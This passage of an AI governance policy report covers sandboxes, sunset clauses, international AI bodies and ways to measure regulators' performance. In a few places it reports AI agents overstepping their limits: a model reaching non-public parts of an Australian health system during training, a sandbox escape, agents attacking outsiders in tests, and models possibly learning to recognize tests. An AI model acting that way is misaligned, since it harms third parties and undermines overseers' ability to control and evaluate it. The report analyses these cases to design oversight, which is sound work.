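A sandbox also needs a rule to relax. Utah could offer Doctronic a valuable exemption because the law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Few American rules prevent a developer from releasing a frontier model, so a sandbox would have little to offer developers in return for accepting supervision.

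Pilots of regulatory procedures are more promising. A regulator could ask a few developers to use a new incident-reporting channel for six months and send some simulated incidents through it. The regulator could then measure how long each report took to reach someone who could act on it, without exposing anyone to a dangerous model. A limited release to vetted users can also reveal common faults, such as safeguards that block legitimate work. But evidence about catastrophic risks has to come mainly from contained tests and research on how models work.

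### Is a sandbox just deregulation?

Critics can fairly say that a company with relief from a rule has an exemption, whatever the government calls it. Some governments seem to prefer a particular result from their sandboxes. The British government asked in its consultation whether successful pilots should lead to permanent reforms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Science Technology and Innovation closes consultation on AI Growth Lab*. Waivers under the SANDBOX Act could last up to ten years, and one that long would be hard to describe as a test.

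Past trials have led regulators both to loosen rules and to add them. The US Federal Aviation Administration used to ban commercial drone flights at night unless the operator had a waiver. It granted more than a thousand waivers and received no reports of accidents under them. Based on this evidence, in 2021 it allowed routine night flights but required lights visible from three miles away and extra training for pilots. The new rules kept some of the waivers' main conditions.

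In Kenya, by contrast, a trial ended with more rules than it began with. In 2007 the central bank let the phone company Safaricom start M-Pesa, a mobile payment service that no existing law clearly covered. One condition was that customers' money stay in trust at commercial banks. Kenya adopted full regulations for such services in 2014.

Utah tightened the terms of Doctronic's pilot while it was running. The company could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescription renewals across all drugs. It must now complete 250 for each group of drugs, and the state has removed two drugs from the list. However, these changes bind only Doctronic.

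A stronger example might be Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, which the AI office supported. It restricts what companies can do with users' personal information. The office also has a pilot with ElizaChat, a mental health app for school districts, but the law probably owed more to the office's other research. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) describes panels, focus groups and a survey of licensed professionals, and says the office was already working on legislation.

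The objection is therefore too broad, but the danger is real. A government can reduce it by deciding in advance which results would end the relief, and by publishing those conditions. It should also refuse to extend a trial from which it is no longer learning. England's trials of rental electric scooters began in July 2020 and were supposed to last 12 months, but the government has extended them several times, so a temporary exemption has become the normal arrangement in some cities.

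### Sunset and review clauses

Legislators can make whole institutions provisional, not only exemptions for single firms. A sunset clause ends a law or public body on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires somebody to examine the law or body by a certain date, but leaves it in place if nobody acts.

The act that created Utah's AI office has a repeal date, which the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) postponed to 1 July 2027. A deadline like this makes supporters explain what the office has achieved. It can also give critics of a law some bargaining power. In 2015 several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act were about to expire, and Congress renewed them only in a law that also ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Without the deadline, opponents of bulk collection would have found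 it much harder to get a vote on ending it.

But a sunset clause can end a protection that almost everyone supports. In 2006 Congress created a temporary programme to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants, and renewed it several times. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it again. The programme expired a few days later because one senator had blocked a quick vote, and federal inspectors lost their power to enforce the rules.

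Renewal also gives lobbyists a regular chance to reopen what an earlier legislature settled. The EU's Digital Omnibus shows what can happen when lawmakers reopen a technology law, although it did not result from a sunset clause. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, before most of the duties for high-risk systems had begun (Euronews, 2025). One of its changes helps firms that have outgrown the definition of a small business, and ACT, a trade group for app developers, says it "pushed for directly" that change (*What European startups and SMEs should know*, 2026). Many public-interest groups, unlike large companies and trade groups, cannot afford to take part every time a law comes up for renewal.

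Reopening a law can also strengthen it. The same amendments prohibited further uses of AI and gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role.

The choice between a sunset clause and a review clause should depend on what happens if the legislature does nothing. A sunset clause suits relief from a rule, because inaction restores the protection. A review clause is safer for a duty to report incidents or a power to inspect, because inaction leaves the protection in place. If legislators still want an expiry date for a safety body, they can require an independent evaluation well before it and let the body continue for a fixed period if they miss the deadline.

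If Utah's act expired in 2027, companies like Doctronic would lose their special terms and the ordinary law on prescriptions would apply again. It would be more serious if a frontier AI regulator expired, because most countries have no older law to fall back on.

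## What can international bodies do?

A national regulator can give orders only to companies in its jurisdiction, but models and agents cross borders easily. In June 2026, during an internal training exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Because the developer was American and the system was Australian, neither government could have dealt with the whole event alone. Openly released models are even harder for one country to control, because a country that bans one cannot recall the copies people abroad have downloaded.

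Testing institutes can also reach different conclusions about the same model, for example if one gives an agent much more computation than another does.

The hardest problem is fear of falling behind. A government that slows its own developers may hand the lead to a rival, unless it can check that the rival has slowed down too. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that competition between the United States and China has stalled discussions on global AI governance.

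### Seven kinds of institution

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, sorts 49 proposals for new international bodies into seven models by what the body would do. By December 2026, governments had tried some of these models much more than others.

| Model | Older example | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | International AI Safety Report; UN scientific panel |
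| Political consensus and norms | UN climate conferences | UN Global Dialogue; AI summits |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Network of testing institutes; Council of Europe convention |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency | None |
| Stabilization and emergency response | 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents | US-China incident channel, agreed but not yet defined |
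| Joint research | CERN, the particle physics laboratory | None of comparable size |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Gavi, which helps poorer countries get vaccines | Possibly the World AI Cooperation Organization |

Without creating a new body, governments can apply existing international law to AI, extend the work of existing organizations, or regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad, as the EU does with companies that want to sell in its market. According to the review, states have lately preferred such options to founding new organizations, which proposals based on decades-old bodies often overlook.

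### What climate scientists and nuclear inspectors can see

Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, assess published studies; the panel does no research of its own. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings later. Much of the evidence is public, including temperature records from satellites and weather stations, which don't depend on oil companies' cooperation.

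An AI panel has much less to read, because developers keep many of their test results private. The review cites Bak-Coleman and others, who argue that restricted data would make a panel on digital technology far harder to run than the IPCC. It also cites Roberts, who points out that almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the IPCC. Speed is another difficulty, since a full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, longer than ChatGPT has existed.

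The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, can carry out its own inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. The inspectors count fuel rods, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They also have a threshold to work with, since the IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. If a country breaks its agreement, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council.

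Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency looked mainly at declared sites and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency has since obtained wider access in many countries. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

An AI inspector would have no physical material to measure, because a model's weights are a file that people can copy. Experts have also not agreed on an amount of computing or a test score at which a model becomes dangerous. Large data centres are easier to find because they use so much electricity, but from outside, training a dangerous model looks much like training a harmless one. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier development can be constrained in ways that outsiders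 can verify and audit. They may be right, but Wallsten found that most methods for monitoring large training runs were still unvalidated proposals.

The politics are also less favourable. The United States, China and the three other nuclear powers that the treaty recognizes accept IAEA inspections only at facilities they volunteer. The United States and China have most of the leading AI developers, so an AI agency that gave them the same exemption would miss most of the companies it needed to inspect. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept any verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes.

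### What the existing bodies have produced

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of national testing institutes, began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists the founding members as institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

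The network works mainly on methods. In one joint exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian government, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). A single institute could easily miss a safeguard that fails in a language its staff don't speak.

Members have also agreed on some principles, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, estimate the uncertainty in their results and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. Members had not yet agreed on how much to disclose when a published method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

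In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose benchmarks, which settings and scoring rules make results comparable, how to bring out a model's full ability, and what to log.

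If institutes follow the guide, scores from Singapore and London should become easier to compare. But the network took 20 months to produce it, and further guidance, particularly on agents, is still to come. Agents that OpenAI and AISI were testing attacked outsiders in the month the guide appeared.

The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent in AI to an IPCC assessment. An interim version came out in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit asked for it, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Two short updates also came out in autumn 2025 because a yearly report was too slow to keep up with the field. Governments nominate advisers but do not approve the text line by line, which makes the report faster to produce than an IPCC assessment but easier for a government to ignore.

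The UN has its own scientific panel. Its 40 experts began three-year terms on 12 February 2026 (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). They published a preliminary report in July, when the Global Dialogue, a forum where governments discuss AI policy, first met. Neither body can make rules. The panel and the International AI Safety Report cover overlapping subjects, but the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, so countries that were not at Bletchley have more reason to accept the panel's findings.

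The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, is the only one of these bodies to have produced a binding treaty. Its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Parties must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom in how they address risks from private companies, and they can exempt national security.

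Like the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes research, but the convention still applies when testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could argue that it therefore covers an agent that breaks into a health system during a test. But each country supervises itself, and the parties meet to discuss progress instead of sending inspectors.

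### The September proposals

On 21 September 2026, as the UN General Assembly was gathering, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement (President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The number of countries rose to 21 the next day and to 26 by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

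The signatories want companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing by independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

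The last request would fill the empty enforcement row in the table, but it is only a request to explore the idea and commits nobody to adopting it. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Only five of the testing network's ten members were on the first list of signatories. Most of the signatories have no frontier developer to regulate, so their influence comes mainly from being customers. Developers would not want to lose the combined market of Germany, Canada, Spain and Australia, and these countries could make independent testing a condition of sale without waiting for the UN.

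OpenAI published a rival plan on the same day. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, explains, the United States would lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models, working through the American testing institute (CAISI at the time), the other national institutes and industry bodies. The standards would cover three subjects:

- how to measure the amount of AI research that AI does by itself inside a company
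- which automated research should trigger immediate review by a person
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

An OpenAI official told Axios that the incident standards should apply to tests before deployment as well as to real-world events (Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). That would improve on California's law, which did not cover OpenAI's own sandbox escape in July.

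But the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to use them. OpenAI compares this to aviation, where countries share standards without giving up national authority. The comparison supports more regulation than OpenAI proposes, because national authorities use the shared standards to certify aircraft, and an airliner without a certificate cannot carry passengers. Other governments may also hesitate to adopt standards that pass through the American institute, which reports informally to the White House and no longer publishes its research.

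### Washington and Beijing

President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and would encourage the technology instead, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen on 19 November, while President Xi Jinping called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

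China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and offers developing countries more cooperation on open-source models. In November a UN committee approved a Russian resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) presents the vote as a split between Western governments and a Chinese-led group of mostly poorer countries. China gives up little by supporting the UN as long as no UN body asks to inspect a Chinese developer.

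After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the Chinese and US governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for notifying each other of incidents (Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Chatham House's description of cooperation as "near impossible" therefore looks too pessimistic about exchanging warnings, though not about inspections.

By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would warrant an alert or what should happen after one. Christopher LaRoche, quoted by EconoTimes, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the countries might begin by exchanging nonsensitive technical information.

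The nuclear industry had a similar gap before the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident only after radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power plant two days later. Within five months, governments agreed a convention that requires countries to report the time, place and likely cause of any nuclear accident that could release dangerous radiation across a border. An AI channel needs at least that much detail. It also needs to be more reliable, because a country may have no alarm that goes off when a foreign agent enters its computers.

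### A few willing states or all of them?

The Institute for Law and AI's review notes that small clubs such as the G7 can often move faster than larger bodies because their members already agree on a good deal. The evidence from AI is mixed. The first version of the International AI Safety Report took only six months, but the UN panel published its preliminary report 22 months after governments agreed to create the panel in September 2024. The ten-member network took about as long to finish one guide.

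Expertise is a stronger argument for a small group. The institutes in the network have people who can test a frontier model, while most UN members do not. Chatham House adds that the UN's search for consensus tends to weaken texts until everyone can accept them. The November vote avoided that problem but drew 57 objections.

The case for universal membership rests mainly on legitimacy. According to Mills, a UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported slowing frontier AI but warned that this must not become "a new form of gatekeeping", while Türkiye asked for a UN convention. Exporters of nuclear technology have faced a similar objection. In 1975 seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet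 Union, began to agree rules on what they would sell. The group got results within a few years, but countries outside it have complained ever since that it is a cartel.

Which countries an international body needs as members depends on its task. A limit on training needs only the few countries with frontier developers, but it would achieve almost nothing without both the United States and China. A group of friendly democracies would therefore be unsuited to this task without China, however well its members worked together. A system for incident warnings needs almost every country, because an AI agent can attack a computer anywhere.

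The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, shows how a small group of countries can grow. About two dozen countries signed it in 1987. Members restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every UN member eventually joined. An AI agreement could offer countries access to models and testing expertise if they accept common rules. But the American government and the largest American producer of the chemicals backed the protocol, and nobody expected the chemicals to determine which country would be the most powerful.

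UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by the end of 2027 (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). The G20, which includes the United States, China, India and the EU, may offer an earlier opportunity. Stanciuc reported that Burnham wants to use Britain's coming G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block any text he considered global regulation.

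## How can a new institution's performance be measured?

Most of the new AI safety bodies are only a few years old, and they report their performance mainly by counting their own work. In its annual report, DSIT (2026), the British department that funds AISI, told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, secured access agreements with the major developers and grown to over 100 technical staff. These figures measure AISI's activity but don't show whether it has made anyone safer.

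Activity is what an institution does, such as running tests or receiving reports. Intermediate results are changes that follow from this work, such as developers fixing faults or an auditor catching false claims. Outcomes are changes in what the public ultimately cares about, mainly harm avoided. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) describes an OECD framework that also includes inputs, such as a programme's budget, because a policy can be adopted without the resources to carry it out.

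Activity is the easiest measure to collect, because the numbers are already in a body's own files and nobody has to work out what caused what, but it is also the least informative. If an incident office receives 20 reports one year and 60 the next, there may have been more accidents, or developers may have started to trust the office. An institute that needs a high test count can run many short tests.

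Administrative measures of performance can be misleading, as American hospital inspections show. Private accreditors inspect about four in five hospitals on behalf of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), much as independent verification organizations (IVOs) would check AI developers. According to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), the accreditors averaged between 85% and 99% from 2017 to 2019 on measures such as sending letters on time and updating a database. In 2019, state inspectors re-inspected 99 of these hospitals and found that 42 had serious faults the accreditors had missed. CMS later recognized that its measures were "administrative in nature".

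Outcome measures can also be uninformative if they have little to do with the body's work. DSIT's only key indicator for "technology you can trust" is the share of adults who have recently experienced potentially harmful content online. AISI could do excellent work on cyberattacks without affecting this number.

Britain's National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending, reports at all three levels. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) puts the financial benefit of its work in 2025 at £2.6 billion. The NAO also lists 61 value-for-money reports and says the government accepted at least part of 96% of its recommendations. An AI body could easily report how many of its recommendations were accepted, although a government can accept advice without following it. It would struggle to estimate its financial benefit, because nobody can calculate the cost of a disaster that did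 not happen.

### Why a quiet record proves little

A body that exists to prevent disasters will want to take credit for years without one. Suppose disasters happen independently of each other, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The probability of seeing none in *T* years is:

P(no disasters) = e^(−λT)

To find the highest rate that is still plausible after ten quiet years, set this probability to 5%:

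e^(−10λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.3 disasters a year, or nearly one every three years. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After *n* operations without one, the risk could still be as high as 3/*n*. Showing from experience alone that AI disasters happen less than once a century would take about 300 years without one.

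A decade without a disaster is weak evidence that a regulator works, because it could easily have happened without the regulator. If a regulator halved the rate of disasters from an average of one every ten years to one every twenty, the chance of a decade without a disaster would rise from 37% to 61%.

Both assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI. The rate probably changes with each generation of models, so years without a disaster under older models are weak evidence about newer ones. Disasters may not be independent either, since a single flaw in a widely used model could cause several at once.

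Regulators can instead count more common events that sometimes lead to disasters, as the nuclear industry did with unplanned shutdowns. An AI body could publish how often agents act outside their limits during tests. AISI's figure for July 2026, 10 runs out of 122, is such a rate. Rates from different years would be comparable only if the tests stayed similar, and a falling rate could also mean that models had learned to recognize tests. Such measures can also miss other dangers. American reactors already had far fewer unplanned shutdowns when workers found the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

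### Estimating incidents that nobody reported

An incident office cannot count the incidents it never hears about, but it may be able to estimate them by comparing its records with someone else's. In an invented example, the office receives 40 reports in a year, independent researchers find 30 incidents, and 12 appear on both lists. The office therefore knew about 12 of the researchers' 30 incidents, or 40%. If it also knew about 40% of all incidents, the total is:

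40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 are missing from both. With numbers this small, the total is uncertain even if the method's assumptions hold. A standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 65 to 130 for the total.

Researchers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate numbers of events such as deaths and workplace injuries. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compares an official register of 70,063 injuries with an insurer's list of 44,075. The two lists shared 31,189 injuries. The simple formula gives about 16,000 injuries on neither list. The study adjusted for workers' sex, age and country of birth, and estimated about 13,500.

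*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four conditions for the method:

- Appearing on one list does not change an incident's chance of appearing on the other.
- Researchers can correctly match entries that describe the same incident.
- Every incident has the same chance of reaching a given list.
- The set of incidents stays the same, so both lists must cover the same period and use the same definition.

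AI incidents would probably break the first and third conditions. Developers are very likely to report a famous case like the Hugging Face breach, and researchers are very likely to find it, so it would usually appear on both lists. Suppose six of the 12 shared incidents in the example were famous enough to be certain of appearing on both. Without them, the lists have 34 and 24 incidents, with six in common, which gives an estimate of 136, or 142 once the six famous incidents are added back. The original estimate of 100 would therefore be much too low, and it would overstate the share of incidents the office knew about.

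Other errors make the estimate too high. If researchers failed to recognize three of the 12 matches because the descriptions were vague, the estimate would rise to 133. Researchers could easily miss matches between AI incident databases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. The two define incidents differently, and the AI Incident Database sometimes groups several related events under one title.

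A third list of incidents helps because researchers cannot tell from two lists alone whether the lists depend on each other, as *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains. But another list compiled from news reports would add little. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that databases of this kind overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Reports from security firms or victims would be more useful because they miss incidents for different reasons.

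An experiment with AI agents' activity logs supports this advice. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the software that carried log records. A separate ledger held the true number of actions. When estimates combined two kinds of log with a record of what the agents had changed, the 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs (97%). Counting another 23 runs that had integrity problems as failures lowers this rate to 90%. With the two logs alone, which tended to lose records at the same time, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

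Theodoro also simulated logs that were more likely to lose actions that the record of changes could not show. When such losses were a fifth higher, the range was barely wider than before but contained the true number only 19% of the time. An incident office could likewise publish an estimate that looked precise but was badly wrong. It should therefore publish its assumptions and treat the estimate as a rough check on reporting.

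### Checking the checkers

The hospital re-inspections show how a supervisor can measure the quality of private audits. State inspectors visited a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's inspection, without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS then calculated the "disparity rate", the share of re-inspected hospitals where the accreditor had missed a serious fault. The rate was 42% in 2019.

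The disparity rate was much lower for agencies that care for people at home, at 8%, but accreditors missed the same proportion of serious faults there as in hospitals. State inspectors found serious faults in eight of the 84 agencies they re-inspected, and accreditors had missed seven of those eight. In hospitals, they had missed 42 out of 48. The disparity rate was lower for the agencies because it depends heavily on how common faults are. A supervisor of AI verifiers should publish both the disparity rate and the proportion of serious faults missed, or verifiers with careful clients will look more skilled than they are.

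CMS assumes that a fault found on the second visit was already there on the first, which is not always true. An AI supervisor could avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the exact model version and records the verifier examined.

Verifiers must also not know in advance which audits will be re-checked. The United States is about to give up this secrecy in healthcare. A rule issued in June 2026 replaces re-inspections with visits on which state staff accompany the accreditors, to reduce the burden on hospitals, according to the hospital engineering society ASHE. The rule takes effect on 16 June 2027 (GAO (2026)). Accompanied visits can reveal poor technique, but accreditors are likely to be more careful when someone is watching.

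Planting faults is another way to test a verifier. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) describes how this is done for ARGUS, a software tool that looks for weaknesses in studies of climate policy. Nobody knows the true effect of a carbon price, so the tool's developers insert a known flaw into a study and run ARGUS on both versions. They then measure whether it finds the flaw, locates it correctly and raises false alarms. A supervisor could similarly give AI verifiers a practice case in which a failed test is missing from the records. Verifiers would look better than they are if the planted faults were easier to find than real ones.

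### A lottery for inspections

Re-checks measure whether auditors find faults, but not whether their work prevents harm. One of the best studies of that question comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which chose some of its workplace inspections by lottery.

Each year OSHA listed workplaces with high injury rates. Local offices often could not inspect all of them, so they entered the number they could manage and software picked that many at random. The workplaces it did not pick formed a natural comparison group. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied 16,141 entries from the 2001 to 2010 lists, of which the software had picked 6,977 for inspection. It found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

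Johnson and colleagues published their plan before analysing the results, which made it harder to choose a method because they liked its answer. They also tried possible methods on 500 made-up lotteries, to see which most reliably showed no effect when there was none.

The result is less certain than the 9% figure suggests. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that under the original plan, being picked reduced serious injuries by only 3%. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. One difficulty was that after four years OSHA had inspected only 78% of the workplaces it picked and had also inspected 28% of the others. The funder estimated a 4% reduction for the workplaces OSHA inspected but did not adjust for the later inspections in the comparison group,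 which probably explains part of the gap between 4% and 9%.

The injury data also came from the employers themselves. An inspection might lead them to keep better records, which would hide a fall in injuries, or to conceal injuries to avoid another visit, which would exaggerate one. The researchers therefore focused on injuries serious enough to keep people off work, and repeated the analysis without employers that OSHA had cited for poor records. Later injury data were missing for 15% of the sample, but the share was about the same in both groups.

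An earlier study supports the larger estimate. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4%, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024).

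The lottery also showed that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces most likely to improve afterward, which were not always those with the worst past records.

### Designs for a small industry

A lottery would work for an AI regulator that oversees thousands of hospitals or employers, but it is much harder to use with frontier developers. If a regulator randomly chose three of six developers for a new kind of audit, there would be only 20 possible groups. Even if all three audited companies did better than the other three, there would be a 5% chance of getting that result if the audit were useless.

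A body can get a larger sample by randomizing something smaller than a company. A trial in King County, which includes Seattle, randomly assigned half of the food safety inspectors to spend one day a week for 16 weeks inspecting restaurants with a colleague. The two scored violations independently, according to the legal scholar Daniel Ho, who helped design the trial. Stanford Lawyer reported that inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations began to cite more, which made the inspections more consistent. A testing institute could try the same with its evaluators, but the comparison would be less reliable if those with partners passed on what they learned to the others.

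Assigning verifiers to developers at random, which worked in the Gujarat pollution experiment, would also show which verifiers are unusually strict or lenient. It would fail if developers could reject their assigned verifier, or if most verifiers had conflicts of interest.

A regulator can estimate a new duty's effect by staggering its start dates, so that some companies, preferably chosen at random, must comply a year before the rest. Both groups face the same advances in AI during that year, so comparing them is more reliable than comparing companies before and after the duty begins. But companies in the second group may prepare early, which would make the duty look less effective than it is. Legislators may also be unwilling to leave the second group without a safeguard they believe in.

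Comparing states doesn't require a lottery, but it can miss a law's effects when they spread to other states. New York's law, for example, starts a year after California's, but a developer that writes a safety framework for California will probably use it for models it sells in New York too. The two states could then have equally safe models even if California's law had worked very well. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* uses OSHA's lottery to study this kind of effect, examining whether inspecting one workplace changes injury rates at others owned by the same company. State comparisons are more promising for rules on local users of AI, such as hospitals, if the states had similar trends before the rules began.

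Another option is to compare companies just above and below a legal threshold. The US Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* used this design for 7,045 workplaces, alongside a randomized trial of 2,520. The design would work less well for SB 53, because few developers are close to its revenue threshold and some might change their behaviour to stay below it.

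### What a new body could publish each year

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that AISI's work "strengthens safeguards in real systems". Annual figures would let Parliament judge how often this happens. A new body could start with six measures, and an outside auditor should check a sample of the underlying records.

| Measure | What to publish with it |
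|---|---|
| Share of new frontier models tested before release | Models the body could not test, and how much time and access it had for the others |
| Serious faults found, and the share fixed before release | Severity, time taken to fix them, and cases where the developer released the model anyway |
| Time from an incident to its discovery, to a report and to a warning for other developers | The slowest cases as well as the median |
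| Share of planted faults that evaluators or verifiers found | False alarms, and who designed the faults |
| Serious faults and false claims that audits missed, according to random re-checks | The number of re-checks, and how many found any serious fault |
| Estimated number of unreported incidents | The lists used, the likely range and the main reasons it could be wrong |
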